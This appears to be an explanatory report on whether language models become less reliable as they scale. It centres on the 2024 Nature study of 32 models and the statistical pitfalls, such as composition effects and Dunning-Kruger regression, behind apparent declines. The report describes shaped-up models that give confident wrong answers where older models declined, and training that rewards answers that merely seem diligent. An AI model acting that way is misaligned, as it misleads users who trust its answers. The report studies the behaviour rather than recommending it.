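# Do Language Models Become Less Reliable as They Scale, or Do the Measurements Make It Seem So?

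## What would it mean for a larger model to be less reliable?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Since about 2020, developers have made these models far bigger, and the models have improved on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

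Some researchers report that larger models are less reliable in some respects. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, described newer models that gave wrong answers to questions older models had left unanswered. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks about concepts that do not exist, the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models made things up more often than some smaller models of the same families. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) begins by stating, without qualification, that bigger language models are less reliable. These three reports concern different behaviours, but the word "reliable" is broad enough to cover them all.

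### Scaling up and shaping up

Scaling up a language model means making it larger or training it on more data with more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, came in sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

Shaping up turns a raw model into a shaped-up one by changing its behaviour after its initial training. Developers do this by instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions carried out well), by human feedback (rewarding the responses that people prefer) or by filtering the output. Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters has a raw version, which continues whatever text it receives, and a shaped-up chat version, which answers questions. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", the raw version might well continue with more quiz questions.

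A new release is often both larger than the last one and more heavily shaped, so comparing the two is not enough to determine which change caused a difference in reliability.

### Right, wrong and declined

Zhou and colleagues classify each response as correct (*c*), avoidant (*a*) or incorrect (*i*). The three shares of responses add up to 1. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is correct, "I'm not sure" is avoidant and "Sydney" is incorrect.

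OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly, declined to answer 1% and got 75% wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini is better by two points, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

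Some output, like the raw model's extra quiz questions, cannot be read as an answer. Zhou and colleagues count this non-conforming output as avoidance. This puts a raw model's rambling in the same category as a chat model's reply of "I don't know", although only the chat model's reply resembles caution.

From the three outcomes comes a ratio that matters a great deal in this dispute, the wrong-answer share:

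*i* / (*a* + *i*)

One measure of unreliability is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions. Zhou and colleagues call it ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. It is 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and uses almost the same ratio, which it calls the "hallucination rate". Its denominator also includes partly correct answers.

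A model's answering threshold is the level of confidence above which it answers rather than declines. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how a scoring rule implies a best threshold. If declining gets 75% of the credit for a right answer, and a wrong answer gets none, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, declining gets no credit either, so the best threshold is zero and even a wild guess has a higher expected score than declining.

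### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model can state its confidence in words or numbers ("80% sure"), or researchers can estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the fraction of answers that are correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) questioned eleven models. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points.

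Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence on a hundred answers gets about eighty of them right. Discrimination is how well confidence, or the choice to decline, separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 60% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated but gives it no discrimination. A model that reported 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one would discriminate perfectly, but it would be extremely overconfident on a hard test.

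Researchers usually score discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Yona and colleagues found that published scores on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. The model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its errors down to 5%. Good calibration did little to help, because right and wrong answers often had similar confidence.

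Measurements of real models also show that confidence signals with similar calibration can differ in discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals whose average calibration errors were nearly equal, between 0.036 and 0.043. The signal based on behavioural consensus had more than double the resolution (a measure of discrimination) of the models' verbal confidence. A few papers, among them *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination.

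### Meanings of "reliable" that disagree

Someone who calls a model reliable may mean that it makes few errors overall, or that few of the answers it does give are wrong. They may mean that its errors fall where people expect them, or that its confidence tracks its correctness. A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

One example is OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which includes gpt-5-thinking, a mini version and a still smaller nano version. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a third-party listing, gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for all three, and the other columns are calculated from those.

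| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, per answer given | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |

The largest model makes the most errors overall and has by far the highest wrong-answer share, but it makes the fewest errors per answer given. The large model is therefore more reliable for a user who acts on every answer, while mini is more reliable for one who mainly fears false statements. The figures for mini match OpenAI's own, but OpenAI may have trained the three models differently, so the table illustrates the arithmetic without establishing the effect of size.

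The same thing happens across companies. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues recorded a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 26% for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. But GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Haiku only 16%. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with about 58% of Haiku's. Newer models still rank differently on accuracy and hallucination rate. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

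Difficulty concordance is how closely a model's successes and failures follow what people find easy and hard. When it is high, errors fall where people expect them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of addition. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators and their errors did no harm. Later models could add fifty-digit numbers, so people began to trust them, but then a model would fail at 3913 + 92. The later model is a much better calculator, but it is harder to use safely because its user doesn't know when to check its answers.

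Reliability can also mean calibration or consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models repeatedly on multi-step tasks such as web research and customer service. Calibration generally improved with model size, but consistency from one run to the next often got worse. Larger models do seem to be more consistent across small changes in wording. They tended to do better in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), with an exception in the Qwen3 family.

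Chakrabarti's claim concerns another property, the rate at which a long response deteriorates. On one set of long factual questions, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) began its responses with 63% of its claims unsupported, and that rate rose by 14%, in relative terms, by the end. The largest model (32 billion) began at 11%, and its rate rose by 153%, to roughly 28%, which is still lower than the small model's starting rate. Calling the larger model "less reliable" is defensible if it means that its responses deteriorate faster, but not if it means that the model is wrong more often, because it was wrong less often.

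### Four readings of a reported decline

If a study finds that one of these measures gets worse as models grow, at least four things could explain it.

In the plainest sense, a larger model is less reliable if it does worse than a smaller one on the same questions. It gives wrong answers to questions that the smaller model answered correctly or sensibly declined to answer, and its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers to trust. Showing this requires comparing the two models' answers question by question.

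Alternatively, the larger model may be just as able to tell what it knows but answer more readily, so that its discrimination is unchanged and its answering threshold is lower. OpenAI's o3 may be such a case, although it differed from its predecessor o1 in more than size. On a set of questions about people, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, against 47% and 16% for o1 (figures reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false. If both rates are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 29 points more of them than o1, with 12 points more right answers and 17 points more wrong ones. A lower threshold would produce roughly this pattern, since the newly attempted questions are the ones a model is least sure about. Weaker discrimination could also produce it, and we can't tell which happened from the totals alone.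 The difference matters because a developer can raise a threshold much more easily than restore a lost ability.

A third possibility is that the change is real but comes from shaping rather than size. If people reward responses that sound helpful, training on their feedback may teach a model to stop saying "I don't know". When developers also shape their largest models most heavily, wrong answers increase with size even though size doesn't cause them. Comparing raw and shaped-up versions of the same model, like the LLaMA 2 pair, tests this directly. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, since shaping may have its effect by lowering the threshold.

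Finally, the trend may be a measurement artifact, meaning that the method would produce it even if the property of interest did not change. One common source is a composition effect, in which an average or ratio changes because different items are counted, not because any item is handled differently. When Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, and the firm explained that this was "not model regression".

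The wrong-answer share is subject to the same effect, because it is calculated only over the questions a model fails to get right. A small model might get 20 of 100 questions right, decline 40 and get 40 wrong. If a larger model correctly answers 30 of the questions the small one declined and treats the rest the same way, it gets 50 right, declines 10 and gets 40 wrong. Its wrong-answer share is 80%, compared with 50% for the small model, although both get the same 40 questions wrong.

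### A real change with a mistaken cause

A decline that users notice can be real even if one explanation for it has been ruled out. In 2023 a widely shared test seemed to show that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of the test's 500 numbers, all of them prime, and the June version 2.4%. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second trial with 500 composite numbers, in which the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was working out whether the numbers were prime, so the apparent loss of skill was a change in the default guess.

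That correction was probably a little too strong. In *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested prime and composite numbers together and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which they traced in part to the June version's weaker response to requests for step-by-step reasoning. So GPT-4's behaviour had changed, though its underlying capability may not have. People who had built software around its old behaviour had good reason to complain, even if they were wrong about the cause.

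Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for more than two decades. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the reported tendency of the people who do worst on a test to overestimate themselves most. Critics have shown that a similar pattern can appear in random data, partly through regression toward the mean, the tendency of extreme scores on one measure to go with less extreme scores on another. The dispute concerns a graph that plots the gap between self-assessment and performance against performance, so performance enters both axes. A plot of a model's overconfidence against its accuracy is built the same way.

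## What did the 2024 Nature study find?

Zhou and colleagues published their study in *Nature* on 25 September 2024. They tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, all more than a year old by the time of publication. Ten belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family and twelve to BLOOM, an open project of the research group BigScience. None was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before it answers, so the results describe an earlier generation of models than the one people use now.

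The paper's title states without qualification that larger and more instructable models become less reliable, while the abstract says only that they "may have become less reliable". Zhou and colleagues define a model as reliable, from a user's point of view, if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and work around. They report that the models became less reliable by this standard while becoming more accurate.

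### Thirty-two models and five kinds of question

The ten GPT models range from GPT-3 ada, with 350 million parameters, to two versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. The first four are raw and the other six are shaped-up. The LLaMA models include four sizes of the first version, all raw, and three sizes of LLaMA 2, each in a raw and a chat version. BLOOM comes in six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, each with an instruction-tuned version called BLOOMz. LLaMA 2 and BLOOM therefore provide nine matched pairs of raw and shaped-up models. These pairs are better evidence about causes than the GPT results, although press coverage focused on GPT-4.

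Each model answered questions from five benchmarks, or sets of test questions.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
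| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human difficulty ratings |
| Transforms | Reformat, edit or extract information | 730 | Length of input and output, and the number of edits between them |

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail on the questions that people find hard, so they needed a difficulty score for every question. In S1, the first of two human studies, people recruited online judged how hard questions were and tried to solve some. The researchers picked the measures of difficulty that best matched these judgments and converted them to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50 and a 16-letter anagram scores 97, while adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35.

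Some benchmarks have high difficulty scores for almost every question, because most of the participants were not experts. Naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, for example, scores 92. The study's plots divide each benchmark into 30 groups of equal size, ranked from easiest to hardest. An "easy" geography question is therefore easy only relative to other geography questions, and most people would still expect to get it wrong.

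The researchers also wrote 15 versions of the instructions for each benchmark, drawing on textbooks, exams, scientific literature and the internet. One version for addition begins "Make the addition of", and another begins "The sum of". Every model received every question in all 15 wordings. The researchers used no system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always output the most probable next fragment. Other conditions differed somewhat, including the maximum length of a reply.

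The study produced about 4.2 million answers, too many to read, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into correct, avoidant and incorrect with simple text-matching rules, which they describe as very accurate. Refusals on ethical grounds also counted as avoidant.

### Six indicators

The study summarises each model's behaviour with three measures, each with two versions. The correctness version compares right answers with everything else. The prudence version groups right answers with avoidant ones and compares both with wrong answers. Irrelevant text counts as avoidant, so a model that produced nothing else would have a perfect prudence score without being prudent in the ordinary sense.

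The proportion is simply the percentage of responses that are correct, or that are prudent.

Prompting stability measures whether a response stays in the same group when the wording of the question changes. Zhou and colleagues take a response that was correct, pick one of the 15 wordings at random for the same question, and ask how likely the new response is to be correct too. They do the same for responses that were not correct, average the two probabilities and stretch the result to a scale from 0 to 100. Written out, with *s* for each probability, the average is

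½ (*s*<sup>correct</sup> + *s*<sup>not correct</sup>)

Two models that are each right 60% of the time can have stability scores of 0 and 100. The first would get every question right under nine of the 15 wordings and wrong under the other six. The second would get 60% of the questions right under all 15 wordings and the rest wrong under all 15.

The third measure, difficulty concordance, is highest when a model succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails on everything beyond it. It differs from correlation because a model's success can decline steadily with difficulty, giving a strong correlation, without any clear point at which a user should stop trusting the model.

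The researchers averaged each indicator over the five benchmarks. This is how the shaped-up models compared with the raw ones:

| Indicator | Correctness version | Prudence version |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | Higher | Lower |
| Prompting stability | Higher | Higher |
| Difficulty concordance | Lower | Not much different |

### More right answers, and steadier ones

Accuracy rose with scaling and shaping in all three families. Among the shaped-up models, the later GPT-4 build, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model and the largest BLOOMz did best on the proportion of correct answers and on both kinds of prompting stability. On the other three indicators, they did no better than other shaped-up models and sometimes did worse.

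The raw models were very sensitive to wording, even on a task as unambiguous as addition. GPT-3 davinci and the raw LLaMA models could solve some easy questions only with certain wordings, so part of their low accuracy comes from the prompts. Shaping removed much of this sensitivity. The improvement was large for GPT and more modest for LLaMA, and some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

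Zhou and colleagues also found that some wordings worked better than average on hard questions and worse than average on easy ones. A user who settles on a wording because it solved a hard problem may therefore get more wrong answers to easy questions.

### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

The study made headlines for its finding about avoidance. Avoidance fell drastically from GPT-3 ada to text-davinci-003, a shaped-up model that OpenAI released in 2022, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA family shows the same change, but it is smaller.

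José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, said of language models in an interview with *Nature*, "They are answering almost everything these days." He added that this means more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues found that raw models tended to produce non-conforming output, while shaped-up models tended to produce plausible wrong answers instead. When shaped-up models did avoid a question, they were more likely than raw models to express ignorance. The researchers call this a positive trend, but they found it inconsistent and too weak to make up for the overall fall in avoidance. Desmarais (2024) wrote in *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, a report for Euronews, that earlier models "would say they could not find the answers" or needed more information, but that isn't how the study describes the raw models.

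A cautious model would avoid more questions as they got harder, but these models mostly did not. Avoidance rose with difficulty in only a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science, and even there the correlation was weak. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off as the questions kept getting harder. Wrong answers usually increased faster than avoidance.

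The study found little sign that the shaped-up models declined more often on the questions they were more likely to get wrong, even though they can decline in plain words. This result is harder to dismiss than the fall in avoidance itself, which did users little harm if the older models' avoidance was mostly rambling.

### No difficulty level without errors

All the models became less accurate as questions got harder for people. The correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition, so a person's sense of difficulty is a fair guide to where a model will do worse. But Zhou and colleagues could not find a level of difficulty below which users could stop checking the models' answers.

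No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even at the lowest difficulty level. GPT models failed on easy anagrams, and both GPT and LLaMA models failed on the easiest questions in locality and transforms. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

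A model's mistakes on easy questions would matter less if people caught them. In the second human study, S2, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, participants typically marked between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as correct. Zhou and colleagues found a safe region, where the model made few errors and people missed few of them, only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check, since anyone can see, for example, whether a word uses the right letters.

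Participants recognised hard questions as hard, but this did not make them reject more of the answers. Hernández-Orallo concluded that people "are not able to supervise these models". That probably describes casual use fairly, but it is a strong conclusion to draw from a survey in which non-experts judged answers on graduate chemistry and obscure geography. A professional with reference books might do much better.

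### The trend against training compute

To distinguish the effect of scaling from that of shaping, Zhou and colleagues plotted avoidance, incorrectness and the wrong-answer share against training compute, with separate trends for raw and shaped-up models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is a convenient summary of scale because it reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

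The scaling analysis covers the 26 models with known compute, 17 raw and nine shaped-up. The largest used about 1,260 times as much compute as the smallest. The analysis excludes the six shaped-up GPT models because their compute figures were not available. The scaling trend therefore does not reflect the near-disappearance of avoidance in GPT-4, the study's most striking result.

Shaped-up models avoided questions much less often than raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. The nine pairs are fairly convincing evidence that shaping caused both changes, at least with the methods Meta and BigScience used.

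The effect of scale is more surprising because incorrectness did not fall with compute, even though correct answers became more common. Among raw models, incorrectness rose considerably, so avoidance must have fallen enough to offset the increases in both correct and incorrect answers. The wrong-answer share also rose steeply, which is the basis for the claim that larger models are more "ultracrepidarian".

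A composition effect cannot fully explain the raw models' rising wrong-answer share, because their wrong answers also rose as a share of all questions. But the output that declined was mostly non-conforming. A larger raw model may be better at recognising that a question calls for an answer, and so produce more text that the scoring rules could classify as right or wrong.

### The researchers' own explanation

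Zhou and colleagues suggest that the decline in reliability with scale and shaping "may well be the result of the specific aspirations for these models", and they do not argue that it is inevitable. Developers wanted high benchmark scores, and a model can raise its score by solving more hard questions while still failing on some easy ones. Developers also wanted models that seem diligent, and a model that offers some answer looks more diligent than one that declines to answer.

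The paper gives a possible mechanism for each. Larger training sets tend to include more difficult material, which may dominate what the model learns at the expense of simple examples. During shaping, developers have usually penalised answers that hedge or sound uncertain. Anthropic's researchers had made "never evasive" an explicit aim in a 2022 paper on training a harmless assistant. Both mechanisms are reasonable guesses, because the study did not test either by training models differently.

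If the explanation is right, developers could reverse the trend by changing what they reward. Zhou and colleagues propose collecting many more human judgements of how hard questions are and whether outputs are right, and using them to train models whose errors people can predict and detect. For medicine and other critical fields, they suggest models that can decline to answer, or a second AI system that checks the first.

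One of the study's co-authors has since begun work on this. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a method that estimates how confident a model is in each answer, then replaces any answer below a chosen threshold, say 80%, with "I don't know". Unlike most earlier work on such thresholds, the project takes into account how difficult people find each question. The aim is for a model to either answer a simple question correctly or decline. How well this works will depend on how well the confidence estimates separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

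Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), is less cautious than the paper. In it, co-author Wout Schellaert concludes that the models "are becoming increasingly unreliable from a human point of view". The release also cites a 2022 prediction by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the mismatch between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models might diminish over time, and presents the study as evidence that it has not.

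### Limits and outside reactions

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their participants were mostly non-experts, which raises the difficulty scores. They chose natural-sounding prompts but did not know how often people use each kind. They covered only three model families and left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, which "may show different dynamics".

That last limit was the main concern of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, about two weeks before the paper came out. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) called o1's absence perhaps the study's biggest limitation, because a model that reasons before answering might avoid some of these problems. Josep Curto, also at UOC, regretted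 that the study left out both o1 and GPT-4o, but thought such a study has to fix its list of models at some point because new ones appear so often.

Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, blamed the journal for the study's lack of newer models, since *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023 and took more than a year to publish it. He thought the conclusions probably extended to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were technically similar to their predecessors. He was more doubtful about o1, because he had tried some of the paper's example prompts by hand on the preview version and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

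Kaltenbrunner also objected to the tasks. He said that anagrams, additions and questions about distances between cities are especially difficult for language models, and that few people use the models for them. The objection is fair for anagrams, because models process text in fragments that often span several letters, without direct access to the spelling. It applies less to the transforms benchmark, which includes tasks such as shortening a meeting agenda or alphabetizing a patient's medicines. Both GPT and LLaMA models also made errors on that benchmark's easier tasks.

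Landymore's news article *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds* listed o1 alongside GPT-4 among the worst offenders, although the published experiments did not include o1. The article also carried the harshest outside comment, from Mike Hicks, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow. He said that the behaviour looked like "what we would call bullshitting" and that the models were getting better at pretending to be knowledgeable. The study's data cannot settle whether that description is right, because the researchers recorded the models' answers but did not measure their confidence.

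### Newer models

The mention of o1 may have come from a separate document, in which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from four models that were not in the paper: o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. The examples showed all three problems again. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" when the answer was "yummy". Both o1 models often took 50 to 140 seconds on a very hard question and then gave a wrong answer, with no indication that the question was beyond their ability.

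Zhou and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, and the way they chose them supports that description. To show mismatched difficulty, they paired a success on a hard task with a failure on an easy one. To show sensitivity to wording, they paired a prompt that worked with one that did not. They took the questions that the models should have declined to answer from the hardest 1% of each benchmark. Such examples prove that the failures still occurred, but not how often, and they are compatible with Haya's impression that o1-preview was much better than GPT-4. In its press release, the university nonetheless said that the three problems "remain problematic" in newer models, without mentioning that the evidence was anecdotal.

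*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) tested later models more systematically. It removed mistaken and ambiguous questions from a set of fairly simple benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. Almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, which agrees with the *Nature* study's finding that no range of easy questions is free of errors. Most of the original benchmarks contained too many faulty questions to show whether a model was reliable. Errors in the answer key or the automatic scoring could also explain a strong model's last few failures on the *Nature* study's easiest questions, but they could hardly explain LLaMA's failure to reach 60%.

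Models also remain sensitive to wording, some much more than others. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, GPT-5 followed instructions about the number of words in a reply 96% of the time, but scored 88% on a stricter measure based on ten versions of each prompt. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 83% to 40%.

The evidence on declining to answer is more mixed. In *PhantomBench*, the test about non-existent concepts, the Qwen 3 models generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest, with 32 billion, broke the trend, so scale did not have a steady effect. Further training on a specialist subject had no consistent effect either. A medical version of Google's Gemma 3 made things up 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general version, while a biomedical version of Mistral 7B did so 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the original.

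No one appears to have published a formal comment on the *Nature* study or a reanalysis of its data, although the material for a reanalysis is public. The journal released a peer review file with the article, and Zhou and colleagues posted the questions, prompts, model responses, grades and survey answers on Zenodo, a public research archive. They protected the files with a password and posted it in the same place, so that people could open the files but programs gathering training data would not.

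## How can data without the Dunning-Kruger effect seem to show it?

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reported the Dunning-Kruger effect in four experiments with Cornell University students. Regression toward the mean is one of several statistical explanations for the results. Some of these imply that low scorers did not really overestimate themselves, while others accept that they did but explain the overestimation differently.

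### The 1999 experiments

In the first experiment, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared the students' ratings with those of professional comedians. Another 45 students took a 20-question logic test, 84 took a 20-question grammar test, and 140 tried 10 card puzzles about logical rules. The students also estimated their percentile among their peers, where 50 is average.

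Kruger and Dunning sorted the students by score into four roughly equal groups, or quartiles, and plotted each quartile's average actual percentile and average estimated percentile as two lines. The actual line necessarily climbs steeply because the students were sorted by score. The line of estimates is much flatter and lies above 50, so the gap is widest among the lowest scorers. Across the four experiments, students in the bottom quartile scored in the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves in the 62nd.

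In three of the experiments, students estimated how their test score ranked:

| Test | Bottom quartile: actual | Estimated | Gap | Top quartile: actual | Estimated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | +50 | 86 | 68 | −18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | +51 | 89 | 70 | −19 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | +40 | 90 | 79 | −11 |

The gaps can look different when students estimate their number of right answers instead of their rank. On the logic test, the bottom quartile got 9.6 questions right and thought they got 14.2, while the top quartile got 16.9 right and thought they got 14.0. In Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn’t What You Think It Is*, the mathematician Eric Gaze uses these figures to argue that neither group was terrible at judging itself. His argument fits the card puzzles less well, because the bottom quartile solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten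 and believed they had solved 5.5.

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that unskilled people carry a "dual burden", because the skill needed to do a task is often the skill needed to judge how well someone has done it. A person who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and also fail to notice that they are bad.

Two of their results support this explanation without relying on the quartile graph. When students graded five classmates' grammar tests, the bottom quartile's grades correlated less with the true scores than the top quartile's (0.37 against 0.66). In the card-puzzle experiment, half the students then received a short lesson in solving such puzzles. The bottom-quartile students who had the lesson lowered their estimate of their own right answers from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who did not raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. This is good evidence that learning to solve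 a problem helps people see that they got it wrong. But it doesn't show how much of the gap in the original graph comes from people's inability to see their mistakes, and the statistical objections are about that graph.

### Regression toward the mean

Yarkoni's *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't* (2010) illustrates regression toward the mean with antidepressant trials, in which patients tend to improve on the placebo as well as on the drug. Some of that improvement is a placebo effect, but people also tend to enter a trial when they feel unusually bad, and many would have improved anyway.

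The same thing happens with self-estimates. Let *x* be a person's score and *y* their self-estimate. If the relationship is a straight line, the average self-estimate among people with score *x* is

E(*y* | *x*) = *μ*<sub>y</sub> + *β*(*x* − *μ*<sub>x</sub>), where *β* = *ρσ*<sub>y</sub> / *σ*<sub>x</sub>

Here *μ* stands for an average, *σ* for a standard deviation (a measure of spread) and *ρ* for the correlation between scores and self-estimates. The slope *β* is how many points the average self-estimate rises for each extra point of score. When *β* is below 1, self-estimates rise more slowly than scores, and the two lines on the graph cross or converge.

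In the extreme case, self-estimates are unrelated to scores, so the slope is zero. Suppose the self-estimates average 50. Percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so the four quartiles have average scores of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, but each quartile's average self-estimate is 50. The bottom quartile therefore overestimates itself by 37.5 points on average, and the top quartile underestimates itself by the same amount.

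Gaze and his colleagues gave 1,154 simulated people random scores and random self-estimates, and found a gap of 37.5 points between the two among the lowest scorers. Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016), in *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, used random numbers to model the answers of the same number of real people. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, cite a 2002 paper in which Phillip Ackerman and colleagues had already drawn a similar graph from simulated numbers with a correlation of 0.19.

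Low scorers may still overestimate themselves even though random data can produce the same pattern. If real people's self-estimates were unrelated to their skill, they would have no insight into their skill, and those in the bottom quartile would wrongly believe, on average, that they were in the middle of the class. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), writing that even if the pattern is an unavoidable consequence of measurement error and variation between people, "it's still happening".

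The random data do undermine the graph as evidence for the dual burden, Kruger and Dunning's theory that unskilled people are worse at judging themselves than skilled people are. In the simulation, everyone is equally bad at it, and the low scorers still overestimate themselves. The graph therefore cannot show that low scorers have a special deficit. It also cannot support Gaze's more hopeful conclusion that people have "an innate ability to gauge their competence and knowledge". He relies on a separate study of real students for that. Among the 1,154 real people, self-estimates correlated with scores at 0.60, so the estimates were far from random.

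Magnus and Peresetsky distinguish a slope below 1 from an imperfect correlation. A class of timid students might all know their exact percentile but report a number closer to the middle, following the rule *y* = 40 + 0.2*x*. Their self-estimates would correlate perfectly with their percentiles, with a slope of 0.2. In a class of poor guessers, self-estimates might spread over the whole scale but have a correlation of only 0.2 with scores. Both classes would produce the same quartile graph, with the bottom quartile 30 points too high and the top quartile 30 points too low. A teacher could work out every timid student's rank from their self-estimate but would learn very little from the guessers' estimates. In the terms used for language models, the timid students have bad calibration but perfect discrimination.

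### A general better-than-average bias

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the regression objection in their 1999 paper. They conceded that regression "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom, but pointed out that regression alone should produce equal errors at both ends. In their data, the bottom quartile's error was nearly four times as large as the top quartile's.

Krueger and Mueller's *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) attributes the asymmetry to most people's belief that they are better than average, whatever their skill. (Joachim Krueger and Justin Kruger are different people.) Magnus and Peresetsky mention a survey in which 42% of engineers placed their own work in the top 5% among their peers. This kind of bias raises self-estimates at every skill level, which widens the gap between estimated and actual performance at the bottom and narrows it at the top.

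Suppose self-estimates average 65 and the slope is 0.2:

E(*y* | *x*) = 65 + 0.2(*x* − 50)

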